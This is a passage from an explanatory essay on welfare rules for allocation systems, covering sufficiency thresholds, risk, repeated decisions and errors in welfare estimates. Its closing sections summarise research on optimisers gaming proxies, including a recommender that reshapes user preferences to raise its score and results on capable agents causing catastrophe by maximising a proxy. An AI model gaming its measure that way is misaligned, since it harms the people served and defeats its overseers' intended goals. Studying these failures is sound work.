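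The number of people who reach the threshold is hard to maximise when goods are indivisible and differ in value. If each good is worth the same to everyone, and everyone needs the same amount to reach the threshold, the problem is bin covering, which is NP-hard. Even with two people, the program has to find out whether the goods can form two piles that are both large enough. Suppose two people each need 15, and the goods are the five from the prioritarian example, worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. Only one way of dividing the goods lifts both people. The simple program's split of 17 and 13, which lost only a little on the prioritarian score, lifts one person instead of two.

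A crude method can guarantee bringing at least half as many people up to the threshold as the best possible allocation would. The system gives goods to one person until they reach the threshold, then moves on to the next. If we count any good worth more than one person's need as worth exactly that need, each person lifted receives less than twice their need, and anyone left below the threshold at the end has received less than one need. So if the method lifts k people, the goods are worth less than 2k + 1 needs in total, and no method could have lifted more than 2k. The smaller the goods, the closer the method gets to the best possible number.

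### What exact maximisation does

Suppose a larger group of 1,000 people has welfare levels spread evenly from 0 to 20, each unit raises anyone's welfare by 1, and the system has 400 units. The line is 10, so about 500 people are below it. Maximising the number of people at or above the line lifts the 200 people between 6 and 10 to exactly 10 and gives nothing to the 300 people below 6. Minimising the sum of squared shortfalls lifts the poorest 200 people to 4, and none of the 500 reaches the line. The plain shortfall rule ranks both allocations equally, because each unit spent below the line reduces the total shortfall by one unit, whoever receives it.

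Headcount maximisation therefore leaves out the people who are hardest to help. It can also waste resources. In the four-person example, giving the spare 7.5 units to Ana, giving them to Dee and throwing them away all score the same. An exact maximiser's choice among these options depends on an arbitrary software detail, such as the order in which a table lists people.

The two-stage rule has the opposite problem, because it keeps giving resources to people below the line however little they gain. Lifting Ana, Ben and Cho would take 20.5 units, so Dee gets nothing until the supply exceeds that. If Ana gained only 0.01 per unit, she alone would need 800. *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2024) makes this objection to strict priority in general. Some people will always have rare diseases or accidents that leave them below any reasonable threshold, and helping harder and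 harder cases would absorb all discretionary spending, so nobody could consume anything above the minimum. Crisp's exception for trivial gains would stop the spending at some point, though someone would have to decide which gains are trivial.

Everything also depends on where the line is.

| Threshold | Headcount: units spent | People with enough | Shortfall: final welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 on Ana, 1 on Ben | 4 | (7, 7, 9, 20), 1 unit spare |
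| 10 | 4 on Ben, 0.5 on Cho | 3 | (5.75, 10, 10, 20) |
| 15 | 9 on Ben, 3 on Cho | 3 | (2, 15, 15, 20) |
| 25 | 8 on Cho, 1.7 on Dee | 2 | (2, 8.3, 25, 25) |

Raising the threshold from 7 to 15 makes Ana worse off. At 7 she gets most of the supply under either rule, but at 15 she gets none, because Ben and Cho can absorb more before they reach the threshold. If the threshold is above 56, which no one can reach, the shortfall rule is the same as the utilitarian rule and Dee gets everything.

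On who should choose the line, Basili and colleagues single out a proposal that Dick Timmer made in 2022, called political sufficientarianism, under which fair democratic procedures set the threshold. This gives the decision to people with a right to make it. But voters who choose 15 over 10 out of generosity may not realise that Ana will pay for it, so they would need to see the resulting allocations as well as the standard. (Moving the line is also an easy way for a system or its operator to score well.)

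*Haves and Have-Nots* suggests another approach, which is to treat the uncertain threshold as random and rank outcomes by the expected number of people who reach it. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 8 to 12, the system raises Ben and Cho to 12, using 7.5 units, and Ana still gets nothing. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, someone at 4 has a 40% chance of having enough and someone at 8 has an 80% chance. Gains of the same size below 10 then count equally, so the expected headcount ranks outcomes exactly as the shortfall rule with a line at 10 does. A designer who is very unsure about the threshold therefore has a reason to prefer the shortfall to the headcount.

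### Programmes judged by a cut-off

Schools and hospitals have worked under headcount targets, and their staff responded in similar ways. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 judged American schools largely by the share of pupils who reached a proficiency standard. Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach (2010) compared Chicago test scores before and after the law, and before and after a similar local reform in 1996. Scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. They concluded that where the standard is set affects which pupils get teachers' time.

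In the 2000s the English health service set a target for nearly all emergency patients to leave the department within four hours. Departures then spiked just before the limit, as we would expect from the arithmetic, but this bunching doesn't show that the target did harm. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye later estimated that the target reduced deaths among the patients whose waits it shortened.

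Teachers and doctors have reasons beyond the target to care about the people it leaves out. An optimiser has no such reasons unless someone writes them into its objective, so the Chicago results may understate how much it would neglect those people.

### Repairs

Some defenders accept that maximizing the headcount means abandoning some people, and compare it to triage. Alcantud and colleagues think it is not so implausible to let one person live a decent life when the alternative is that everyone has a life hardly worth living. This defense works best when the threshold is low and marks a real difference between lives. But a low threshold makes indifference above it harder to accept, since many people who are barely getting by then count as having enough. A high threshold makes that indifference reasonable but makes the neglect of people far below it worse. Casal pointed out that no single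 threshold avoids both problems.

Two thresholds might protect the worst-off. The system first maximises the number of people above a minimum, then breaks ties by the number above a higher line. With a minimum of 4 and a higher line of 10, Ana gets 4 units and Ben and Cho still reach 10, for (4, 10, 10, 20) with 3.5 units left over. With a minimum of 7, Ana and Ben take 11 units to reach 7, and only Cho moves up to 10. With a minimum of 8, Ana gets no help. Lifting both her and Ben would take 14 units, so the system can lift only one of them, and the higher line breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The minimum protects the worst-off only if there are enough units to lift them to it. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues for also adding an upper limit, above which people have too much. In this example, an upper limit could stop the spare units from going to Dee, but it would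 not direct them to Ana.

A second rule can decide what happens to the spare units. If the system maximises the headcount and breaks ties by total welfare, Dee gets all 7.5 and the result is (2, 10, 10, 42.5). If it breaks ties by leximin, Ana gets them and the result is the shortfall allocation. Either way, nothing is wasted and strong Pareto holds. But Alcantud and colleagues show that restoring Pareto means giving up a liberal principle they call noninterference, which the headcount satisfies. Under this principle, if society prefers one outcome to another, and one person's welfare then rises in both or falls in both while nobody else is affected, society may not switch its preference to the outcome that is worse for that person. Only a rule that makes one person a dictator can satisfy both this principle and weak Pareto. Designers who chose the headcount because it leaves people alone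 should mind this loss, though those who chose it for its simplicity may not.

*Sufficiency or Priority?* proposes a gentler threshold, called "weak sufficientarianism". Gains below the line count for more the worse off the recipient is, and this extra weight fades smoothly to zero at the line. A tiny error near the line therefore has little effect, and nobody below it has absolute priority. The weights must be steep to make a difference, though. Suppose a gain counts three times as much at welfare 0 as at the line, and its weight falls evenly in between. Ana's gain of 0.5 per unit then counts as 1.3, Ben's as 1.8 and Cho's as 2.4, so all 12 units go to Dee, who gains 3 per unit. Ana gets something only if a gain at her level counts more than six times as much as a gain to someone above the line.

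## Allocating under risk and over time

So far, each allocation has led to one known list of welfare numbers. But a treatment may fail or a delivery may not arrive, so one allocation can lead to several lists, each with its own probability. The system can score every possible list and average the scores, which economists call the ex post approach. Or it can work out each person's expected welfare (the average of their possible levels, weighted by probability) and score that single list, which they call the ex ante approach.

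Under the utilitarian rule, the two approaches always give the same result, because one can add across people and average across outcomes in either order. Under the other rules, they can give different results, and each approach has a drawback.

### A coin flip for one item

Suppose Kofi and Lena are both at welfare 1, and one item would raise whoever gets it to 4. The system can give it to Kofi or flip a coin between them. The expected total is 5 either way, so the utilitarian rule ranks the two plans equally. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a comment on Harsanyi's theorem, the economist Peter Diamond objected that the coin flip is better because it gives Lena a fair chance.

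A prioritarian system with logarithmic weights agrees with Diamond only if it evaluates the flip ex ante. Ex post, either result scores log 4 + log 1 = 1.39, so the flip scores the same as a certain gift to Kofi. Ex ante, each person has an expected value of 2.5, so the flip scores 2 × log 2.5 = 1.83.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that someone who acts for others must follow "higher standards of rationality" than in private life. On his view, if giving the item to Kofi is as good as giving it to Lena, a lottery between them can't be better than giving it to one of them directly. Sen answered that a higher standard need not include this condition on lotteries. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) adds that Harsanyi's premises forbid society from being more cautious than the individuals it acts for, which is an odd result for a higher standard.

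The ex ante approach has problems of its own. Suppose the lottery uses up a little of the item, so that the winner reaches only 3.9. The flip still scores 2 × log 2.45 = 1.79, so the system prefers it to the certain gift. But the flip is certain to leave one person at 3.9 and the other at 1, which the system ranks below 4 and 1. A second problem arises even if the lottery uses up none of the item. Once the coin has landed in Kofi's favour, the system faces the original choice again, and a new flip scores 1.83 against 1.39 for handing over the item, so the system will keep flipping unless it takes into account that Lena has had her chance.

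Marc Fleurbaey gives a larger example in *Assessing risky social situations* (2010). Suppose climate change is certain to do harm, but nobody knows who will gain and who will lose, and nobody's expected welfare falls. An ex ante egalitarian considers it harmless, while knowing that they will eventually judge the result catastrophic by the same criterion.

The worst-off rule has the same weakness. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), which studies where to place a shared facility, contrasts the largest expected burden on any one person with the expected burden on whoever ends up worst off. Suppose patients live at both ends of a one-kilometre street. Each has an expected walk of half a kilometre whether the clinic is built in the middle or at an end chosen by coin flip, but with the coin flip, the patients at the other end always walk the full kilometre.

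### A gamble that is better for everyone

The ex post approach avoids these problems but can choose an option that gives everyone lower expected welfare. Suppose Kofi and Lena can each have a welfare of 5 for certain, or share a gamble with equal chances of leaving both at 1 or both at 9.5. The gamble gives each an expected welfare of 5.25, so it is better for both if the welfare numbers already reflect their attitudes to risk. With logarithmic weights, the certain 5 scores 1.61 per person and the gamble only 1.13, so the ex post system chooses the certain 5. It treats both people as it treated Anandi in Otsuka and Voorhoeve's example.

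Defenders of the ex post approach usually say that expected welfare does not reflect the inequality that risk-taking can cause. This is often a good reply, but this gamble never makes Kofi and Lena unequal.

Fleurbaey's remedy respects everyone's expected welfare when all share the same fate. The system converts each possible outcome into the welfare level that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages those levels. With logarithmic weights, that level for two people is the square root of the product of their welfare levels. The shared gamble is then worth 5.25 and beats the certain 5. If Kofi and Lena tossed separate coins, they might end up unequal, which would lower the average to 4.17, and the system would choose the certain 5.

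The remedy gives up separability. If a third person is at 5 whatever happens, the certain option is still worth 5, but the shared gamble is now worth 4.69. The system therefore refuses the gamble because of someone the choice doesn't affect.

The remedy doesn't help Lena either, because this measure values both a certain gift and a coin flip at 2. D'Aspremont and Gevers discuss a case that separates three plans, and the difference is easiest to see under the worst-off rule.

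| Plan | Lowest welfare, ex post | Lowest welfare, ex ante | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the item to Kofi | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip a coin for the item | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Flip a coin for both to get one or neither | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Many people would rank the plans as the last column does, with the shared gamble first and the certain gift last. Neither approach produces this ranking alone. The economist Elchanan Ben-Porath and colleagues proposed averaging the two in 1997. But the average still ranks the flip above the certain gift when the lottery uses up some of the item, so it keeps part of the ex ante problem. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey instead have the planner choose at random, which gives people the fair chance that Diamond wanted.

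### Why only the sum avoids the conflict

The coin flip also shows why no prioritarian rule can avoid both problems. Kofi and Lena each expect 2.5 from the flip, so it is as good for each as a certain 2.5. If the system respects that, the flip ties with (2.5, 2.5). But the flip leads to either (4, 1) or (1, 4), which are equally good by anonymity. If a plan is as good as its results when all its results are equally good, the flip also ties with (4, 1). So (4, 1) ties with (2.5, 2.5). The same argument works for any pair of numbers, so only the total can matter.

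The philosopher Pietro Cibinel shows more generally that, under weak assumptions, ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance (a plan that is better however things turn out is better) force the planner to rank policies by a sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the planner accepts expected utility theory, but Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, derive the theory from statewise dominance and their other axioms. A designer who wants priority for the worse off must therefore give up statewise dominance, as the ex ante approach does, or ex ante Pareto, as the ex post approach does.

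In *Consumption, Risk and Prioritarianism*, Adler and Treich (2016) find that, under standard assumptions, an ex ante prioritarian society consumes more today than a utilitarian one and leaves less for a risky future. An ex post prioritarian society usually consumes less today than a utilitarian one.

Risk is even harder to handle when the rule has a threshold. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) extends the two-stage sufficientarian rule to uncertain outcomes. The first stage minimises the expected shortfall and still has absolute priority. With a threshold of 10, a one-in-a-million risk that Cho ends up at 9 instead of 10 therefore outweighs any certain gain to Dee. Adler and colleagues count this attention to small risks of severe hardship as a distinctive feature of the rule. For an allocator it is a serious problem, because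 hardly any real plan reduces such risks to exactly zero, so Dee's gains would almost never count. Adler and colleagues also show that a rule that only adds up shortfalls avoids the clash with expected utility theory, but that rule ignores gains above the threshold. An ex ante version gives risk too little weight. If Cho faces an even chance of 1 or 20, her expected welfare is 10.5, so she counts as having enough despite the even chance of ending up at 1.

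The ex ante and ex post approaches also differ in how hard they are to compute. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) studies how to divide goods of uncertain value so that nobody prefers someone else's share. A program can efficiently convert the ex ante version of this problem into one without uncertainty, but the ex post version is computationally hard. In the paper's examples, an allocation that is envy-free ex ante can have less than a 1% chance of being envy-free once the values are known, and one that is envy-free with 99% probability can still fail the ex ante test.

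### Repeated decisions

*On the fair division of a random object* (2019) suggests that fairness in expectation is justified if the same decision comes up many times. Luck then tends to even out, but only if the same people are present each time and there are enough rounds. A system that keeps records can use them to even out allocations instead of relying on luck.

Suppose Kofi and Lena each have welfare 1 on a day without an item and 4 on a day with it, and the system lends the item to one of them on each of two days. If the system adds the logarithms of their welfare each day, every day scores 1.39 whoever gets the item, so lending it to Kofi twice scores the same as taking turns. If it instead adds the logarithms of their two-day totals, taking turns gives totals of (5, 5) and a score of 3.22, while lending it to Kofi twice gives (8, 2) and 2.77. The logarithm of a total is not the sum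 of the daily logarithms, so separate daily scores cannot represent the two-day score.

Hall and colleagues separate two choices a designer must make: whether to apply the rule to each round or to the whole period, and whether to apply it ex ante or ex post. In their example, a system twice assigns an unpleasant task to one or both of two people. Doing the task alone is a burden of 10 for that person, and splitting it is a burden of 8 for each. The table gives the largest burden on either person under each of the four criteria, so lower is better.

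| Criterion | Split both times | One person, then the other | Flip a coin each time | Flip once for who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each round, ex ante | 16 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Each round, ex post | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Whole period, ex ante | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Whole period, ex post | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Judging each round ex post makes splitting the best policy, even though it gives both people a burden of 16 instead of 10. Only the whole-period ex post criterion distinguishes between the two kinds of coin flip. Under both, each person has a 50% chance of doing the task in each round, but separate flips give one person both tasks half the time.

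This is why a policy may have to take account of what happened earlier to be fair ex post over the whole period. Under the other three criteria, a policy based only on the current situation and the date can be optimal. A fixed rota is enough for whole-period ex post fairness if nothing unpredictable happens, but not if chance affects who gains.

Hall and colleagues show that the system can store a running total of each person's costs instead of the whole history, and that standard planning methods work again once it treats those totals as part of the current situation. However, the number of possible totals grows as quickly with the number of people as the number of ways to divide the 12 units does.

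Hall and colleagues also simulated 1,000 weeks in which a bus operator used the worst-off rule to share four spare buses between a city, where demand varies from day to day, and a suburb. Equalising the benefits every day left the zones with less over the week than the other criteria did. The ex ante criteria relied on forecast demand and came close to equality in a typical week, but left a large gap when every day was busy. Tracking past benefits and compensating for them kept the gap much smaller in both kinds of week. It is an open question how long past benefits should count, since few people would want a bus allocation from ten years ago to affect today's.

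### A few policies for a whole family of rules

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from numerical rewards, usually relies on those rewards adding up over time, so that the best action is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and the value of what follows. A concave function of the total does not add up over time in this way, so researchers need special methods. They call the whole-period ex post score the expected scalarised return and the ex ante score the scalarised expected return.

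*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) recommends expected scalarised return when a single run matters most, and scalarised expected return when the system runs many times and rewards accumulate. If each run affects different people, though, a good result for one group doesn't help the group that lost out in an earlier run.

They score policies with power means. For N people with positive rewards x₁ to x_N, the power mean is

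((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x_N^p) / N)^(1/p)

for p up to 1. At p = 1 it is the average, which gives the utilitarian rule. As p approaches 0 it becomes the Nash product's ranking, and as p falls without limit it becomes the minimum. For known outcomes, it gives the same ranking as an Atkinson rule with γ = 1 − p. Under risk the two can differ, because the power mean is the equal level of welfare that Fleurbaey averages. A system that maximises its expected value would therefore accept the gamble that Kofi and Lena share.

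People disagree about what p should be, and a small change in it can produce a very different policy. Kim and colleagues therefore look for a small portfolio of policies in which, for every p, one or more achieve at least a fraction α of the best possible score.

1. Start at p = −ln N / ln(1/α), which is about −13 for four people and α = 0.9. For any lower p, the best policy at this point is already good enough.
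2. Find the best policy for the current p, then search upwards for a higher p up to which that policy still reaches the share α. Power means never fall as p rises, so checking the ends of an interval is enough to cover everything inside it.
3. Add a new policy at that higher p and repeat until p = 1.

They prove that the number of policies grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. With κ = 100, this expression is about 44 for α = 0.9 and 7 for α = 0.5. The bound doesn't depend on the number of people, but it holds only if every reward is above zero and the problem is solved exactly for each p.

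In the four-person example, for every rule in the family, at least one of two allocations reaches at least 82% of the best score. The γ = 2 allocation raises Ana to 6, and the other gives Dee everything and leaves Ana at 2. This portfolio makes the choice clearer, but someone still has to choose between the two.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated taxi routes, simulated disaster aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods, and a maternal health programme in India that decides which women receive calls from health workers. The table shows the share of the best score that each portfolio reached at the value of p where it did worst.

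| Setting | Policies | Their method | Random values of p | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 4 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.609 |
| Health calls | 2 | 0.982 | 0.941 | 0.545 |
| Taxi routes | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Taxi routes | 8 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The last portfolio missed its target of 0.9. Kim and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the learning algorithm, which rarely finds the exact optimum that the proof requires. In all three settings they chose from a fixed set of policies trained beforehand, so the scores don't show how close the portfolios come to the best policy possible. A version of the method that needs less computation repeatedly adds a policy where coverage seems weakest. For the health calls, it reached 0.990 with 7 searches for a best policy, while the full method needed 69 to reach 1.000. For disaster aid, it stalled at 0.921.

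### What control theory can guarantee

Engineers often run allocation systems by feedback, measuring results and adjusting. Hall and colleagues show how to build a welfare function into such a controller. If the system settles quickly and the objective is smooth and usually convex, the controller moves towards the best steady allocation without measuring outside disturbances. But the guarantee covers only that steady allocation. People who lose out before the system settles get no compensation, and their losses can persist if conditions keep changing.

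Other controllers plan several steps ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. For these, Hall and colleagues apply existing theorems to an objective that adds up the social cost at every step. If the plan must end at the best steady state, the long-run average social cost is no higher than the cost of staying there. Under a further technical condition, the system also converges to that state. The condition is plausible for the utilitarian rule and some forms of the Nash product, but maximin generally lacks the curvature that the usual proofs require.

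Nobody has comparable guarantees for planners that apply the rule to each person's total over time, and the simulations show why such guarantees would be useful. In a simulated energy network, a maximin plan gave one household no grid power in the first few steps and made up for it later. A controller that carries out only the first step of each plan before making a new one may postpone that compensation forever.

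In another simulation, reduced line capacity affected three households. The maximin plan spread the burden across everyone, but when the controller ran, the hardest-hit household bore more than under the utilitarian rule. Maximin also raised total cost 13% above the utilitarian total, compared with 4% for the Nash product. Learning makes the problem harder because common methods don't carry over directly to all of these fairness criteria. One example is Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action. Hall and colleagues list efficient and reliable learning for such systems among the open problems.

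## Maximising welfare figures that are wrong or can be influenced

Most of the allocations so far have used correct welfare figures. A real system works with estimates, so when it maximises, it often chooses the option whose welfare is most overestimated.

### Choosing the highest estimate

Suppose 1,000 people would each gain 1 unit of welfare per unit of resource, and the system estimates each person's gain with a normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimates are right on average, but the largest of the 1,000 errors is usually about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. The utilitarian rule therefore gives everything to someone whose estimated gain is about 2.6, and the predicted welfare is about 2.6 times the actual welfare.

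Leximin instead gives priority to the person with the lowest estimated welfare. If all 1,000 people are truly at 10 and the error has a standard deviation of 1, leximin starts with someone rated about 6.8. Helping that person does as much good as helping anyone else, but the system wrongly classes them as being in special need.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all truly worth 0 and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. This overestimate shrinks as the true values get further apart, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected some of their figures.

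If everyone's estimate has the same typical error, the curse exaggerates the expected gain but doesn't make the choice worse. Errors of different sizes can do harm. Suppose everyone would actually gain 1, but the system has good records for 500 people and sparse records for the other 500, so the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.25 in the first group and 1 in the second. The highest estimate is about 1.8 in the first group and 4.0 in the second, so the utilitarian rule gives the supply to the second group almost every time. Leximin also favours the poorly measured group if the errors in estimates of people's welfare levels differ in the same way.

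Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards the average, and pulls noisier estimates further. If true gains vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an estimate of 2.6 from thin records becomes 1.3, while an estimate of 2.2 from good records becomes 2.0, so the second person now ranks higher. The correction requires knowing how much people's true gains differ. It also treats someone with thin records who would truly gain 2.6 as nearly average. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to choose the best option or to estimate how good the chosen option is.

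### Which errors hurt which rule

In the four-person example, suppose the system estimates Ben's gain per unit at 4 when it is really 1. The utilitarian rule gives him all 12 units, for an estimated total of 85. The true total is 49, compared with 73 if Dee had received them. Leximin makes a much smaller mistake, because Ben appears to need very little. It gives him 0.4 units instead of 1.3, and the true lowest welfare falls from 7.3 to 6.4.

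Now suppose the system estimates Ben's gain correctly but puts his starting welfare at 1 instead of 6. The utilitarian rule ignores starting levels, so Dee still gets everything. Leximin gives Ben 4.7 units because he appears worse off than Ana, which leaves her at 5.7 instead of 7.3. The shortfall rule gives Ben 9 units to reach the threshold, when 4 would have been enough, and Ana ends up at 3.25 instead of 5.75.

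The table gives everyone's true final welfare in the order Ana, Ben, Cho, Dee. The threshold is 10, and the headcount rule leaves its spare units unused.

| Rule | Correct figures | Ben's gain overstated as 4 | Ben's start understated as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (2, 6, 9, 56) | (2, 18, 9, 20) | (2, 6, 9, 56) |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | (4.1, 8.3, 16.6, 24.9) | (3.6, 11.7, 14.3, 21.5) | (3.5, 12.0, 14.1, 21.1) |
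| Leximin | (7.3, 7.3, 9, 20) | (7.8, 6.4, 9, 20) | (5.7, 10.7, 9, 20) |
| Headcount | (2, 10, 10, 20) | (2, 7, 10, 20) | (2, 15, 10, 20) |
| Shortfall | (5.75, 10, 10, 20) | (7.25, 7, 10, 20) | (3.25, 15, 10, 20) |

Errors in gains therefore affect the utilitarian rule most, and errors in levels affect leximin and the shortfall rule most. Both kinds of error affect the prioritarian rule, but only mildly, because a person's weight falls as they receive more. This pattern follows from the invariance results, since understating a person's starting welfare shifts that person's scale, which doesn't change how the utilitarian sum ranks allocations.

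Leximin can still give a very bad allocation when gains are mismeasured. In the kind of case Arrow described, it would give Ana all 12 units because of a tiny measured gain that isn't real.

### Placing refugees by predicted employment

In 2018 Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and colleagues proposed that governments use an algorithm to decide where to settle refugees. A model predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each place, and an optimiser chooses the placements that give the highest predicted total without exceeding any place's capacity. This is in effect the utilitarian rule, with predicted employment as the measure of welfare.

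In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) tested how researchers evaluate refugee-matching systems. They simulated refugees who closely resembled real ones, but in a setting where no placement policy could beat random placement. The usual evaluation, which uses a predictive model to score the new placements, still gave an estimated employment gain of around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had claimed gains of 22% to 75%.

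A common defence is to use one model to choose the placements and another, trained on separate data, to score them. This removes errors due to chance, but not errors that both models share. In one of Bastani and colleagues' examples, a treatment ranges from 0 to 1, and the outcome rises steadily to 1 as the treatment approaches 0.99, then drops to 0 at a treatment of 1. A straight line fits the data almost perfectly, but it leads the optimiser to choose a treatment of 1, where the line predicts 0.995 and the true outcome is 0. A second line fitted to new data would make the same mistake. Bastani and colleagues also surveyed 55 papers in *Management Science* that chose a policy from data and reported its benefit. All but two evaluated the policy with a model, and 35 used the same model that had chosen it.

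Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, replied by re-evaluating their original American results with other methods. One of these counts only the refugees whom the resettlement agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to unlikely placements. With the original method, the estimated gain was 13.2 percentage points, from a base of 33.7%. With three other methods, it was between 9.6 and 14.2 points for the same placements. This is fairly good evidence that the curse did not produce the original result, although two of the three 95% intervals included zero. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models may have escaped the curse by pulling predictions towards the average.

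Testing whether an algorithm's predicted gains occur requires an experiment. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026), the Swiss migration authority randomly assigned about 2,000 refugee cases, each a person or a family, to be recommended either the algorithm's choice of canton (a Swiss region) or a random canton under the same quotas. Over three years, the algorithm raised the share of months in work by 2.2 percentage points, from 22.3% (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33 points).

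In the 36th month, individual employment was 4.6 points higher, less than half the 11 points that the team had predicted for Switzerland in 2018. But the trial also had tighter quotas and less data about each person, and it placed people as they arrived. For the algorithm used in the trial, the predicted gain for people placed in 2022 and 2023 was 3.0 points and the measured gain was 3.9, so there was no sign that the prediction was too high.

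The trial's results for 2020 and 2021 were worse, with no clear effect on employment. The model had learned from data collected before the pandemic, and it could hardly distinguish between the cantons it recommended most often.

### When choosing more carefully does harm

Because of the optimiser's curse, the option that looks best tends to turn out worse than estimated. Under worse conditions, a more selective system gets worse results than a less selective one. This is a strong form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the measure as the true goal plus an error and examine how well the options with the highest measured scores meet the true goal.

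How much a more selective system improves the goal depends on how often the measure has very large errors. With normally distributed errors, the goal keeps improving as the system becomes more selective, though the measure gets less useful for telling which of the top options is best. If the goal has an upper limit and the errors have a somewhat heavier, exponential tail, the goal improves and then levels off. With a power-law tail, where huge errors are much more common, the goal improves at first and then falls back to what a random choice would give. This happens because a score far above the goal's upper limit must be mostly error, and with a power-law tail, an error that large is about equally likely whatever the true value is.

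A single typing mistake can have a similar effect. Suppose the true gains of 1,000 people are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and every figure is right except one, which is ten times too high because of a misplaced decimal point. The utilitarian rule gives that person everything unless their true gain is below 0.2. When it does, they gain 1.1 per unit on average, compared with 1 for a randomly chosen person and nearly 2 for the person who would gain most. The equivalent mistake for leximin is storing missing welfare figures as zero in a database.

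For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a limit on how selective a system should be. If the correlation between the measure and the goal is 0.9, choosing fewer than about the top half of the options can backfire. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are rough. In one of their cases where the goal also had a heavy tail, harm began only at about the top one in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, maximising the measure keeps working. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the benign case and notes that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

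These results assume that the size of the error doesn't depend on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop that assumption and construct a case in which harder optimisation makes the true value fall without limit, even though the error averages zero at every true value. In their example, the worst outcomes also have the most extreme errors. Something similar could happen in a welfare system that had the least reliable data about the people it harmed most.

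Maximising a measure can also fail without any random error if the measure includes only some of the things people care about. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). If everything draws on the same limited resources, the optimiser keeps moving resources away from whatever the objective leaves out until each omitted thing is at its minimum. Under some conditions, people end up worse off than if the system had done nothing.

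Suppose someone has 16 waking hours, and their welfare is the square root of their hours of paid work plus the square root of their hours of rest. With 8 hours of each, their welfare is 5.7. If the system's measure leaves out rest, the system moves all 16 hours to work. The measure rises from 2.8 to 4, while true welfare falls from 5.7 to 4. None of the four rules protects against this, because they all use the same mistaken welfare number, and leximin would make the change for the worst-off person first.

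*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves more generally that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy, unless its designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. It also proves that if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, maximising some proxy with even a little detail will improve on the present situation. A system that can only divide 12 units is limited in this sense, while one that can also change people's working hours or preferences is much less limited.

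### Claimants who misreport

Some claimants may also lie to get more, and the lie that pays depends on the rule.

Under the utilitarian rule, Ben gets all 12 units by claiming to gain more than 3 per unit. Under leximin, he gets more by claiming to be worse off than he is or to gain less per unit. If he says his gain is 0.5 instead of 1, he gets 2 units instead of 1.3. Under the headcount rule, Ana does best by claiming to be better off than she is. If she reports her level truthfully, she gets nothing, because lifting her from 2 to 10 takes 16 units. If she says she is at 6.25, she appears to need only 7.5 units, and she gets the 7.5 left over after Ben and Cho receive theirs.

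The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a well-known remedy for dishonest claims under the utilitarian rule. Each person pays for the loss that their share causes to everyone else. If Ben claims a gain of 4 per unit, he takes 12 units that would have raised Dee's welfare by 36, so he pays the equivalent of 36 for units that are worth 12 to him. The payments work only if money is worth about the same to everyone, and Ana might not be able to pay at all. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if there are at least three outcomes and people's preferences over them can take any form, such payments can make honesty everyone's best choice only when the rule maximises a weighted sum. The result doesn't strictly apply when people care only about their own share, but it shows why leximin has no equally general remedy.

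### Systems that change what they measure

A system can also raise its score by changing people's preferences. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a simple recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever it has shown them. The designers know the user's original taste but underestimate how strongly past content will change it. Across 100,000 simulated versions of the recommender, the measured and true scores have a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best measured score has a true score of 986, while the best possible true score is 56,539.

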